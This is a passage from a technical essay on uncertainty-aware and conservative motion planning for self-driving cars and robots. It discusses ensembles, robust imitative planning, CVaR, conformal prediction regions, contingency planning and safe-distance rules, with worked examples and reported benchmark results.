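The middle step holds because $c$ has the lowest score. With $\kappa = 2$ and A as candidate $i$, the vehicle's true risk is at most 1.4%. This limit depends on the planner's uncertainty about A, a candidate the car sees well, and not on how badly the planner might misjudge the others. Without the penalty, the same reasoning would limit the risk only to 2.4% when the planner chooses B.

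A planner that compares more candidates needs to add a larger multiple of the standard error to each risk estimate. Among 1,000 estimates with independent, bell-shaped errors, about 23 are too low by more than two standard errors. The chance that any of them is too low by more than four is about 3%.

### Measuring doubt with an ensemble

The planner also has to estimate $u$, usually with an ensemble of networks. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes the standard method, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed in 2017. Engineers train several networks of the same design on the same data, each from different random starting weights. Each network outputs a mean and a variance for a given input. The average of the variances serves as the aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of the means as the epistemic uncertainty. The networks give similar answers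 where training data are plentiful, but they disagree where data are sparse because their answers there depend more on the starting weights.

Suppose five networks estimate the risk of A at 0.9%, 0.9%, 1.0%, 1.1% and 1.1%, and the risk of B at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3%, 0.6% and 1.8%. The planner has to combine each set of five estimates into one score.

| Rule | Score of A | Score of B | Planner's choice |
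|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00% | 0.60% | B |
| Mean plus half the standard deviation | 1.04% | 0.91% | B |
| Mean plus the standard deviation | 1.09% | 1.22% | A |
| Worst member | 1.10% | 1.80% | A |

The mean is still better than a single network because independent errors partly cancel. With five members, the independent error is less than half that of one. But the mean does not account for the disagreement about B. Using the highest risk estimate penalises disagreement, by an amount that depends on the number of members. If the members' estimates follow a bell curve, the highest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of ten is 1.54 above. Adding members therefore makes the planner more cautious even if the disagreement stays the same.

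The penalty has to use the members' disagreement alone, not the total variance of the outcome. A trajectory either ends in a collision or it doesn't, so if the mean estimate is $\bar p$, the total variance is $\bar p(1-\bar p)$ however much the members disagree. The standard deviation is 10% for A and 7.7% for B, so penalising it would favour B.

When the outcome is a graded cost or reward, the members' estimates of its worst cases can also differ. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) trains a driving policy to maximise the average of the members' CVaR estimates, and measures epistemic uncertainty by how much those estimates differ.

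*Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (2017) described an early application of this idea to robot collisions. A small network predicted the collision probability of a planned sequence of controls, and the planner added to it a multiple of the standard deviation across an ensemble of such networks. Changing the multiple traded performance against safety. The simulations used 50 networks, but the real robot used only five because it had to plan in real time.

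### Robust imitative planning

Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, brought ensembles into a planner for unfamiliar roads. Their method, robust imitative planning (RIP), doesn't estimate collision risk. Each network $q_k$ learns from recorded expert driving how likely an expert would be to drive a trajectory $y$ in a scene $x$. The planner looks for a trajectory that the networks rate as likely and that ends near the goal $G$. The version based on the worst member solves

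$$\max_y \Big[\min_k \log q_k(y \mid x) + \log p(G \mid y)\Big].$$

Filos and colleagues illustrate this with three networks and three trajectories in an unfamiliar scene. One network rates a catastrophic trajectory highest, and another rates a different catastrophic trajectory highest. Each of these trajectories gets a low rating from at least one other network, so the planner picks the third, which is safe.

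A second version replaces the minimum with the average of the logarithms. This is more cautious than averaging the likelihoods themselves because it corresponds to their geometric mean, so a very low likelihood from one network can still rule out a trajectory. If four networks assign a trajectory a likelihood of 1 and the fifth assigns 0.00001, the ordinary average is 0.8 but the geometric mean is only 0.1.

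Filos and colleagues built CARNOVEL, a benchmark in the CARLA driving simulator. They trained every method on one town and tested it on roads with features missing from that town, such as roundabouts, hills and turns that weren't right angles. A run succeeded if the car reached its destination without an accident or a traffic violation. The DIM planner uses a single network of the same kind as RIP's. The "best member" planner uses the same objective as RIP but takes the most favourable rating.

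| Planner | Abnormal turns | Busy town | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIM (single network) | 74% | 47% | 70% | 20% |
| Best member | 69% | 51% | 75% | 6% |
| RIP, average | 84% | 65% | 98% | 38% |
| RIP, worst member | 87% | 63% | 88% | 42% |

The comparison with the best-member planner is the most informative because the two planners differ only in how they combine the networks' ratings. On roundabouts, the planner that scored each plan by its most favourable rating succeeded in 6% of runs, while the one that used the least favourable rating succeeded in 42%, as would be expected from the optimiser's curse. The margins of error were wide, however. On abnormal turns, the standard errors were 14 percentage points for worst-member RIP and 11 for DIM, so the difference between them could be due to chance.

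Filos and colleagues also compared RIP with three versions of two other imitation methods. RIP had the highest success rates on three of the four types of road. In the busy town, a planner that read the true state of traffic from the simulator succeeded 65% of the time, about as often as RIP, but it almost never succeeded on the other roads.

On real recordings from Boston and Singapore, worst-member RIP's trajectories were closer to the human driver's than those of any method it was compared with. In Boston, its average distance from the recorded path was 3.29, against 3.64 for DIM. The best-member planner also beat DIM in Boston, with 3.53, so part of the gain may come from having several networks. Filos and colleagues didn't control which scenes were in the test, so they couldn't tell how many were unfamiliar.

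A planner that fails on more than half of roundabouts isn't safe, and Filos and colleagues proposed that it should request help. They recorded the networks' disagreement four seconds before each of 50 crashes and found it a useful warning sign, while the single network's rating of its own plan was not. In an extended version, AdaRIP, the car hands over to a human driver when disagreement passes a threshold, then updates its networks from what the human did. Success rates on the hardest tasks rose with the number of demonstrations. The simulator's autopilot stood in for the human driver, so the experiment didn't test whether a person could take over in time. Filos and colleagues also warn that updating the networks may erase what they learned earlier.

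Running several networks also takes time. OATML's *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (2020), a blog post from the Oxford group that developed RIP, acknowledges that this might be too slow when the car has to react quickly. *Mimir* (2025), which describes a newer driving system, objects that training several models makes the approach much more expensive to deploy.

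### An ensemble for rare traffic situations

RIP's networks give differing predictions of what an expert would do. *Long-Tail Prediction Uncertainty Aware Trajectory Planning for Self-driving Vehicles* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2022) instead uses an ensemble to forecast the behaviour of other vehicles. The paper focuses on the long tail of driving situations, the many kinds that each occur rarely and so have few training examples.

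The planner generates ten candidate trajectories and gives each a cost for discomfort, delay and distance from the reference path. If a candidate collides with a vehicle's predicted position, its cost is infinite. Each of $n$ networks makes its own forecast, and the planner assigns each candidate the highest of the resulting costs, so one network predicting a collision is enough to rule a candidate out. With $n = 1$, the method is the same as ordinary planning.

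Zhou and colleagues tested it in CARLA on left turns across oncoming traffic that ignored the traffic lights. The well-covered cases in the table are the 10% of situations with the most training data.

| Networks | Plans that led to a collision | Average planned speed | Average planned speed in well-covered cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.91% | 6.89 m/s | 6.38 m/s |
| 2 | 0.77% | 6.66 m/s | 6.35 m/s |
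| 5 | 0.39% | 5.91 m/s | 6.33 m/s |
| 10 | 0.35% | 5.63 m/s | 6.27 m/s |

Using ten networks cut the share of dangerous plans by more than four-fifths and the average speed by 18%. In cases well covered by the data, the speed fell by less than 2%, so the car slowed down mainly where data were scarce, as intended. Most of the safety benefit came from the first five networks. Going from five to ten reduced the share of dangerous plans by only 0.04 percentage points but made the car another 5% slower.

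It is less clear that the networks became better at anticipating the traffic. Zhou and colleagues compared the best of the forecasts with what the other vehicles did. Its error was only 0.3% lower with two networks than with one, yet the share of dangerous plans fell by 60%. The second network may have helped in a few important cases that hardly affect the average error, or the extra veto may have made the planner more cautious. A comparison with a single-network planner that kept larger margins and drove at the same average speed would help separate these explanations. The test recreated situations from the training data, so it included rare situations but not entirely new ones.

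### Doubtful perception and rule-based control

More recent systems also apply the idea to what the cameras see. Ryu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SUPER-AD*, divide the area around the car into a fine grid seen from above. For each cell, a network outputs scores for classes such as road, together with a standard deviation for each score. The system samples from these distributions and averages the results to get the probability $\bar p$ that the car can drive there. It then computes

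$$S = \bar p\,(1-H) + 0.5\,H,$$

where $H$ runs from 0, for a cell the network is sure about, to 1 at $\bar p = 0.5$. Each candidate trajectory is as good as the worst cell on its path, and the planner discards any path through a cell it classes as non-drivable.

A cell with $\bar p = 0.9$ scores 0.71, so the formula makes the planner more cautious about it. But $H$ depends only on $\bar p$, and $S$ always rises with $\bar p$, so $S$ and $\bar p$ rank the candidates in the same order. The formula changes only how strongly the planner favours one candidate over another. The network's uncertainty affects the ranking earlier, when averaging pulls a noisy cell's probability away from 0 or 1.

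Ryu and colleagues had to add a training term that keeps the car near the centre of its lane, because the planner otherwise tended to leave the lane to avoid uncertain areas. Penalising uncertainty had given the planner a new quantity to minimise, and leaving the lane was one way to do it. Their system achieved state-of-the-art scores on NAVSIM, a benchmark of real scenes in which other road users don't react to the car. Its uncertainty estimates come from a single network, which can assign low uncertainty to wrong predictions about an object unlike any in its training data.

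A planner can also respond to uncertainty by relying less on its learned components. *Risk-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Overtaking* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines three sources of candidate actions for motorway driving: a learned policy, the solution from the previous planning cycle, and fixed rules for following distance and lane changes. Another network gives the rules more weight when uncertainty is high. The rules use the observed traffic directly, so they don't inherit errors from the learned model's representation of the scene.

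This system measures uncertainty as the spread of the best plans from the previous cycle. The spread can be wide because overtaking and waiting are equally good. It can also be narrow when the learned model is badly wrong, if the same error makes one manoeuvre look much better than the rest. The system would then keep using the learned policy. The learned model also evaluates every candidate before the final choice, including those generated by the rules, so an error in it can still lead the planner to reject the safe candidate.

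### CVaR as protection against a wrong forecast

A planner can guard against a wrong forecast without an ensemble. Minimising CVaR, as Nishimura and colleagues pointed out, already means minimising the expected cost under the worst distribution in a set around the forecast. This approach is called distributionally robust planning. For futures with forecast probabilities $p_j$ and costs $C_j$,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\sigma(C) = \max_{q}\Big\{\sum_j q_j C_j \;:\; 0 \le q_j \le \frac{p_j}{1-\sigma},\ \sum_j q_j = 1\Big\}.$$

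This is the dual form of CVaR, which *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) and *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) set out. The worst distribution gives the highest-cost future as much probability as its limit allows, then the next highest, until the total reaches 1. In the earlier example, manoeuvre B costs 100 with probability 3%, 10 with probability 7%, and nothing otherwise. At $\sigma = 0.9$, each probability can grow up to tenfold. The worst distribution therefore gives a collision 30% and a near miss 70%, and the expected cost is $30 + 7 = 37$, as before.

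Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, interpret $\sigma$ as a budget for modelling errors. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that this budget covers a whole trajectory, not each step separately. With a budget of ten, the model could be wrong by a factor of ten at one moment, such as when a pedestrian steps off the kerb, or by only about 12% at each of 20 steps.

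If the true distribution is in the set, every trajectory's true expected cost is at most its CVaR. This bound holds for all candidates at once, so it also holds for the one the planner chooses, however widely it searched. But the bound requires the exact CVaR, and small samples tend to underestimate it. Nishimura and colleagues' RAP addresses this problem.

Some of the earlier errors fall inside such a set. For the two-second gap in oncoming traffic, the true risk was 15%, about eight times the forecast of 1.8%, so a factor of ten can cover it. For the pass at 50 km/h, the true risk was 25 times the forecast, which requires $\sigma$ to be at least 0.96.

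If the perception software has missed a person, her forecast probability is zero, and it stays zero throughout the set at any $\sigma$ below 1. A planner that samples futures also gives no weight to any future it didn't draw. Other kinds of set limit how far probability can move rather than the factor by which it can grow. They can allow for a cyclist half a metre further out than in any forecast future, but they help little with a pedestrian whom no forecast includes.

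CVaR also uses the same factor for every candidate. If only collisions count and the forecast risk is 1% for A and 0.5% for B, a planner with $\sigma = 0.9$ still chooses B. An ensemble can do better because disagreement among its members can reveal that B's estimate is more doubtful. Engineers could combine the two methods by making the CVaR factor depend on this disagreement. With a factor of 2 for A and 10 for B, the scores would be 2% and 5%, and the planner would choose A.

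### Searching for errors in the uncertainty estimate

The penalised score is itself an estimate, and the planner searches for the trajectory with the lowest score. It can therefore choose a trajectory because it has underestimated both the risk and its own uncertainty about that risk.

In the earlier example, 950 familiar candidates each had a true risk of 1% and 50 unfamiliar ones each had a true risk of 4%, and a planner without a penalty almost always chose an unfamiliar one. If an ensemble correctly estimates the standard error of the risk estimates as 0.1 percentage points for the familiar candidates and 2.3 points for the unfamiliar ones, a planner with $\kappa = 1$ practically never chooses an unfamiliar candidate.

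But suppose the networks make the same error on five of the 50 unfamiliar candidates, so their estimates nearly match and the reported doubt is only 0.1 points. The planner then chooses one of these five about 36% of the time. The penalty still removes most of the bad choices, but a larger $\kappa$ wouldn't remove the rest, because the score penalises these five as if they were familiar. The reported doubt is also low for every remaining bad choice, so a car programmed to request help only when the networks disagree wouldn't do so.

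Networks can share errors because they usually have the same design, training data and sensor inputs. If each of five networks independently had a 20% chance of missing a danger, all five would miss it only 0.03% of the time. If they always missed the same dangers, they would all miss it 20% of the time, and using the highest of their five risk estimates would be no better than using one network.

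*Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (2025) demonstrates a shared error on artificial data. A standard training technique that discourages complicated functions kept the networks from learning the true curve in one region. Their errors were similar, so the ensemble reported little epistemic uncertainty there. The error was instead counted as noise in the data, although there was almost none. The paper argues that other common methods have the same weakness, including training networks on different resamples of the data.

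*When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (2026) uses an ensemble of networks to predict what a car's sensors will observe next, and cautions that a hidden vehicle may cause no disagreement among them if the visible traffic is easy to predict. Likewise, the networks could all correctly predict that the next camera image will show a parked van, but their agreement would not indicate whether someone is hidden behind it.

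Some ensembles save computing time by sharing components, which makes shared errors more likely. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses an ensemble of several small output networks on top of one shared encoder, the part that turns observations into an internal description of the scene. If the encoder leaves a cyclist out of that description, none of the output networks can take the cyclist into account. A shared formula can have the same effect. If every member computes the collision probability from the same very uncertain position, they will all produce the same diluted value.

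### How well disagreement tracks real error

*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* calls ensembles the de facto gold standard because, in several independent benchmarks of neural networks in general, they were better calibrated than the approximate Bayesian methods tested and better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. It adds that this advantage narrows once the individual networks are properly calibrated.

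For traffic forecasts, *Shifts* (2021) provides 600,000 scenes recorded by the self-driving cars of the Russian company Yandex, with changes in city, weather and time of day between training and testing. Researchers can use it to check whether more uncertain forecasts have larger errors. The usual method is the retention curve, which *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction* (2023) explains. Researchers progressively remove the most uncertain forecasts and plot the average error of those that remain. If the uncertainty is informative, the error falls, and the best possible curve comes from removing the forecasts with the largest true errors first. *Shifts* concluded that uncertainty measures for such forecasts still had much room for improvement. *Forecasting the Past* (2026) uses RIP's disagreement measure as a baseline for a new detector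 of unfamiliar scenes.

*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) partly answers the worry about shared errors. An ensemble trained on one dataset can show only the variation caused by randomness in training, not the variation that would come from collecting different data. The paper measured both and found that randomness in training appeared to account for most of the total, which helps explain why ensembles work well in practice. But an error that every network makes, regardless of its starting weights or its sample of data, adds to neither kind of variation.

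RIP provides some evidence that a stronger search doesn't always find more errors. Filos and colleagues also tried choosing from a fixed list of 64 trajectories taken from expert driving, which was 20 times faster than the gradient search but noticeably worse in unfamiliar scenes. If the main effect of searching freely had been to find trajectories that all the networks wrongly rated highly, the fixed list should have done better. But a list drawn from one town probably lacked the trajectories needed for a roundabout, so the experiment doesn't show how often the free search exploited shared errors.

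Retention curves can't settle this question either, because they cover forecasts for all recorded scenes, not the trajectories that a planner selected for their low scores. Researchers could settle it with the simulator test of chosen and random candidates, if they compared candidates with the same reported uncertainty. If the chosen ones had larger underestimates of risk, the planner would be favouring trajectories whose reported uncertainty was too low. Engineers could then test whether networks with different designs or sensors reduce the errors in the chosen trajectories' risk estimates.

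## Conservative planning and what it costs

Some planning methods rely less on exact risk estimates to keep a car safe. For example, the car may stay out of every place where a road user could plausibly be, or always keep enough room to stop. Such methods usually slow the car's progress, and some create new risks.

### Keep-out regions

A planner can keep the car out of the region around each road user that is likely to contain them, as in Shah and colleagues' experiment. If the position error follows a circular bell curve with standard deviation $S$, this region is a circle of radius $KS$. At $K=2$, the circle has an 86% chance of containing the road user's true position. To allow for the size of the car and the road user, the car's centre must stay at least $R + KS$ from the estimated position, where $R$ is their combined radius.

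The car and the man behind the parked van have a combined radius of 1 metre. At $K=2$, the car must pass at least 5 metres from his estimated position when $S$ is 2 metres, and at least 17 metres from it when $S$ is 8 metres. More uncertainty always enlarges the region the car must avoid, so it never makes a trajectory more acceptable. By contrast, the computed collision probability of a pass at 3 metres falls from 4.1% to 0.7% as $S$ rises from 2 to 8 metres, because of dilution.

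The search can't exploit a correctly sized region either. Suppose the region contains a pedestrian's true position with probability $1-\alpha$, and she doesn't react to the car. A car that stays out of the enlarged region can hit her only if she is outside the original one, which happens with probability at most $\alpha$. Like the CVaR bound, this limit holds for every permitted trajectory at once, including the one the planner chooses. But the limits for several road users add up. With ten pedestrians and a 99% region for each, the collision risk is only guaranteed to be at most 10%.

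The limit is loose because every position outside the region counts as a collision. The woman on the pavement had $S = 1$ metre, so a pass at 3 metres just satisfies the rule with $K=2$. The rule guarantees a risk of at most 14%, but the computed risk at the moment of passing is 1.1%.

Balch and colleagues propose such regions for satellites. If the operator moves a satellite whenever two four-standard-deviation ellipsoids overlap, collisions occur in at most 0.227% of encounters. This assumes that position errors are unbiased and roughly normal, which may not hold for forecasts made too far ahead or from too little tracking data. If the overlap is several days away, the operator doesn't have to manoeuvre immediately and can usually collect more data first, which shrinks the ellipsoids.

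### Regions based on past errors

Conformal prediction sets the size of a region from past forecasting errors, without assuming a bell curve. Engineers take $K$ recorded encounters that played no part in training the predictor and measure the forecasting error in each. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, give the standard rule. If $\epsilon$ is the permitted share of misses, the radius is the $k$-th smallest error, where

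$$k = \lceil (K+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up.

Suppose the engineers have 19 encounters, and the three largest errors are 1.4, 1.9 and 2.6 metres. For 90% coverage, $k = 20 \times 0.9 = 18$, so the radius is the 18th smallest error, 1.9 metres. For 95% coverage, $k = 19$, so the radius is the largest error, 2.6 metres. For 99% coverage, $k$ rounds up to 20, but there are only 19 errors, so the radius is infinite. The engineers would need at least 99 encounters to get a finite radius at 99% coverage, and at least 99,999 to limit misses to one in 100,000.

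The rule works if the next encounter is exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that every ordering of the 20 encounters is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank among the 20, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 18 smallest. A worse predictor makes larger errors, so it gets a larger region.

Engineers can cover a whole path by using the largest error at any time in each encounter, so they do not need to combine separate probabilities for each instant. The region then becomes a tube around the forecast path. In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025), the car adds the tube's radius to its normal safety margin at every step.

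The 90% is an average over both possible sets of recorded encounters and new encounters. With 19 recordings, the radius has a one in ten chance of covering less than about 81% of future encounters. With 1,000 recordings, that figure rises to about 89%. Binny and Dixit therefore use a stricter version that allows for an unlucky set of recordings.

As with calibration, coverage can be good over all encounters but poor beside parked vans. The planner also can't draw a region around someone the car hasn't detected.

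### When other road users react

The same region applies to every candidate trajectory if other road users ignore the car, but if they react, each trajectory leads to different behaviour and therefore to different forecasting errors. In the earlier example of pulling out round a van, the recorded oncoming drivers all had at least five seconds to respond. If the planner chooses a shorter gap that leaves a driver two seconds, the recorded errors are no longer representative, and a region based on them may be too small.

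Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues demonstrated this in a simulation of a car and a pedestrian who moves away as the car approaches. They deliberately left this reaction out of the forecast. They wanted the pedestrian to stay inside the tube in 90% of runs. An initial calibration set the tube's radius at about 0.54, which was too small, and coverage fell to almost zero. The small radius also gave the car a plan that scored better on its objective. Recalibrating after each change of plan without allowing for the effect of the next change also gave almost no coverage at first. A pedestrian who left the tube was not necessarily hit, because the pedestrian was moving away from the car.

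Their correction adds an allowance for how much the new plan might change the pedestrian's behaviour. If $q$ is the radius measured under the old plan, the new radius must satisfy

$$r_{\text{new}} \;\ge\; q + \beta\,\lVert \pi_{\text{new}} - \pi_{\text{old}} \rVert.$$

Here $\pi$ is the car's sequence of controls, and $\beta$ limits how far the pedestrian's path can shift for a given change in those controls. The new plan depends on the new radius, so neither can be computed first. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues solve this by also limiting how much the plan changes with the radius. If $\kappa$ is the product of the two limits, and $q$ is no larger than the old radius, then

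$$r_{\text{new}} = \frac{q + \kappa\, r_{\text{old}}}{1+\kappa}.$$

A second simulation used small drones, with a starting radius of 8 metres, a measured radius of about 1.31 metres and $\kappa$ set to 0.6. The formula gives 3.82 metres, a cautious step towards the measured value. By the fifth update, the radius was about 1 metre. In the pedestrian simulation, the corrected radius settled near 0.78 and coverage stayed at the target.

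The guarantee requires a valid $\beta$, which is hard to establish for real pedestrians. Engineers can estimate $\beta$ from data, but the guarantee then depends on that estimate. The pedestrian simulation also used 1,000 runs of each plan before changing it, which a car could not do on a street. In the drone simulation, even the uncorrected methods avoided every collision. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues say this is because the other drones were trained to avoid collisions, so their behaviour changed little with the plan.

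Binny and Dixit instead recalibrate repeatedly. They run the planner with its current region, collect new errors, move the region's radius most of the way to the value those errors give, and repeat until the radius stops changing. One version also retrains the predictor in each round. They tested this with two and three simulated vehicles.

| Vehicles | Calibration | Permitted misses | Actual misses | Collisions | Reached goal without collision |
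|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Once | 15% | 0.3% | 0% | 90.5% |
| 2 | Repeated | 15% | 12.4% | 0.5% | 96.5% |
| 2 | Repeated, with retraining | 15% | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97.0% |
| 3 | Once | 10% | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| 3 | Repeated | 10% | 11.0% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
| 3 | Repeated, with retraining | 10% | 7.1% | 0% | 97.0% |

A single calibration made the region far too large with two vehicles, causing deadlock in some runs, and much too small with three. Engineers therefore can't assume that ignoring reactions will make the region conservative. Even the oversized region was much safer than none, since 43% of the two-vehicle runs without a region ended in a collision. The calibrated methods' collision rates differ too little to rank them from only 200 two-vehicle runs.

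The guarantee for repeated calibration applies only once the region has stabilised. With three vehicles and no retraining, Binny and Dixit found that the region started to change again if they kept calibrating.

Prashar (2024), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for Adaptive Motion Planning Among Interactive Agents*, enlarges the prediction region only around vehicles whose behaviour departs from the training data. This avoids a wide margin around every vehicle, but the car has to detect the unusual behaviour in time. *When Environments Shift* (2026) considers the more general problem of traffic that differs from the training and calibration data.

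### Keeping a way out

In fail-safe planning, the car follows a plan based on the most likely future, but only while it still has an emergency manoeuvre that would be safe in every future considered possible. If the forecast is wrong, the car can still avoid a collision by braking.

Suppose a car takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. It needs about 10 metres to stop from 30 km/h and 23 metres from 50 km/h. If someone could step out from behind a van 12 metres ahead, the car can stop in time only at the lower speed, whatever probability the planner gives to a person being there. But if the car always had to be able to stop before that point, it would have to slow to 13 km/h at 3 metres away and to under 6 km/h at 1 metre, which would bring traffic almost to a standstill. To pass faster, the car has to leave more room at the side and assume a limit on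 how quickly someone can step out.

Mustafa, Ornia and colleagues (2025), in *RACP*, point out that a safe emergency manoeuvre now doesn't guarantee that another will be available later. It is also hard to tell how close the car is to a collision. Tas (2023), in *Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Partially Observable Environments*, develops a planner that weighs several manoeuvres by their probability while keeping a fallback feasible. When uncertainty is too high, the planner postpones choosing between them. The fallback has to satisfy a chance constraint, so if the planner underestimates the risk, it can still accept an unsafe fallback.

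Contingency planning prepares a separate continuation for each likely future. In the main example in *RACP*, an oncoming driver at a junction may give way or turn across the car's path. A planner restricted to one trajectory that is safe in both cases has to brake. A contingency planner finds a first segment that is safe in both, followed by one branch for each case. The car follows the shared segment while it tracks what the driver does.

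Suppose that braking straight away costs six seconds, while a one-second shared segment lets the car continue if the other driver gives way. If she does so 90% of the time, the average delay falls to

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 6 = 1.5 \text{ seconds}.$$

If she really gives way only half the time, the average delay is 3.5 seconds, but both branches are still safe. An error in the probability therefore adds delay instead of causing a collision. The plan does not protect against a future that the planner left out, such as a cyclist hidden behind the oncoming car.

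The method also assumes that the driver's intention will be clear when the branches separate. If it isn't, the car has to commit to a branch that may be unsafe. Mustafa and colleagues warn that earlier planners could cause a collision if they misjudged when the intention would become clear. Their own planner updates the probability of each intention as it observes the driver, and includes a separate measure of collision risk. The number of possible futures also grows quickly with traffic. If each of five vehicles has two possible intentions, there are 32 combinations.

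*CoPlanner* (Zhong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) adds contingency planning to learned trajectory generators. The system generates several short first segments, checks them for safety, and generates a set of longer futures for each one that passes. If none passes, the car brakes. Otherwise, the system compares the segments that passed by their average score over the longer futures.

A candidate can have the best average score despite doing badly in one branch. If it scores 0.95 in nine futures and 0 in the tenth, its average is 0.855, which beats a candidate that scores 0.8 in all ten. The car may still have time to avoid the bad outcome, because it replans before the branch begins. But when the system compares longer futures, it picks the best average over a small sample, so its choice is still subject to the optimiser's curse.

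### Safe distances by rule

Rule-based safe distances replace the forecast with limits on what each vehicle might do. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a framework from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, is a well-known example, and Tas includes it among the methods for maintaining safety. Suppose that a car travels at speed $v_r$ behind another at speed $v_f$. In the worst case, the car ahead brakes at up to $b_{\max}$. The car behind accelerates at up to $a$ during its response time $\rho$, then brakes at no less than $b_{\min}$. To avoid a collision, it needs a gap of at least

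$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}.$$

If this is negative, the required gap is zero. Two cars travelling at 50 km/h need a gap of about 23 metres if the car behind takes half a second to respond, accelerates at up to 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s² while the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s².

Because the rule contains no collision probability, the planner can't exploit an error in one. The rule still relies on measured speeds and distances, so a planner that searches for the shortest permitted gap will favour gaps it has overestimated. The gap needed also depends on the assumed limits. If a wet road reduces the rear car's braking to 3 metres per second squared, that car needs a gap of 32 metres. If the car ahead hits an obstacle and stops instantly, the rear car needs 35 metres even on a dry road. Engineers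 could assume the worst in every case, but the car would then leave such large gaps that other drivers would keep moving into them.

### Limiting the search

Comparing fewer candidates makes the lowest risk estimate less misleading, but it doesn't necessarily make the car safer. Suppose the true risks of candidate trajectories follow a bell curve with a mean of 1.5% and a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. Each estimate has an independent error that also follows a bell curve, with the same standard deviation.

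| Candidates | Average estimated risk of the chosen one | Average true risk of the chosen one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.85% | 1.17% |
| 200 | 0.33% | 0.92% |

The larger search understates the risk by 0.58 percentage points, compared with 0.33 for the smaller one, but it finds a safer trajectory. If the extra candidates are as varied and as reliably scored as the original ones, it is better to keep them and correct the reported risk.

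Limiting the candidates a planner considers helps when the excluded ones have much less reliable risk estimates. In the earlier example with 950 familiar candidates and 50 unfamiliar ones, removing the unfamiliar ones reduced the true risk from about 4% to 1%. A planner can do something similar by considering only trajectories close to human driving, where its models have the most data, or by penalising departures from a competent planner's trajectory, as TOAD does.

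The drawback is that recordings of ordinary driving contain few emergency manoeuvres. Short candidate lists also limited the performance of both RIP and the planner by Distelzweig and colleagues in unfamiliar or difficult scenes. A limit on the search therefore needs an exception for hard braking and evasive steering, even though the risk estimates for these manoeuvres may be poor.

### Freezing and needless braking

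In a dense crowd, keep-out regions can block every path, so the robot stops. Trautman and Krause described this as the freezing robot problem in 2010. If two pedestrians stand 4 metres apart, and the radii of a small robot and one pedestrian add up to 62.5 centimetres, a margin of two standard deviations around each pedestrian closes the gap once the standard deviation of their positions exceeds 69 centimetres. Forecasts usually become less certain further ahead, so a robot may reject a gap that it could easily use when it got there.

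Prashar links freezing to planners that don't model how people respond to the robot. Pedestrians often make room for a robot, so a planner that accounts for this can find paths through a crowd. But relying on such predictions can be dangerous, as in the earlier example of the oncoming driver who was predicted to slow down. Modelling people's responses can therefore reduce freezing but introduce the kind of error that a search exploits.

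The table gives some idea of the drawbacks of conservative planning. It shows results from 100 simulated runs, with six pedestrians, of the 2023 robot planner that chooses among three finished plans. Each limit applies to a single step of the plan, and the robot counts as frozen if it stands still for more than two seconds.

| Limit on collision probability | Highest computed probability | Froze | Did not complete task | Average duration |
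|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.94% | 16% | 13% | 18.2 s |
| 10% | 4.56% | 15% | 9% | 17.2 s |
| 20% | 7.27% | 8% | 4% | 15.9 s |
| Chooses among all three plans | 4.54% | 5% | 6% | 16.1 s |

The robot's fallback is to brake as hard as it can, but on a road this can cause a rear-end collision. A driver following one second behind at 50 km/h has a gap of 14 metres. If she takes 1.5 seconds to react, she travels 21 metres before she starts to brake, so she hits the car in front if both cars brake equally hard to a stop. A planner that assumes stopping is always safe underestimates the risk of its fallback. Mustafa, Ornia and colleagues add that early braking for an unlikely danger is uncomfortable and confuses other road users.

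### When planners overestimate risk

With the 5% limit, the robot's highest computed collision probability was below 1%. This is an example of the excess caution that Mustafa and colleagues had noticed in earlier chance-constrained planners. If planners commonly overestimate risk in this way, the overestimates could cancel the optimiser's curse.

One cause of this conservatism is that planners add up the risks at each time step, although the sum is only an upper bound on a trajectory's risk. To keep the sum over 20 steps within 5%, a planner can allow 0.25% at each step. If the same 0.25% of possible futures contain a collision at every step, the trajectory's risk is only 0.25%, a twentieth of the limit. If the planner also divides the limit equally among ten pedestrians, it can allow only 0.025% per pedestrian at each step. This may help explain why de Groot and colleagues' bell-curve planner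 stayed so far below 5% once they tightened its limits.

Mustafa and colleagues attribute the caution to treating each step's collision probability as independent. That assumption can't fully explain the gap between 5% and 0.94% in their results, because both figures apply to single steps. Their planner also uses scenario bounds, which require enough sampled futures to guarantee the limit in difficult cases and so tend to be stricter than necessary in easier ones.

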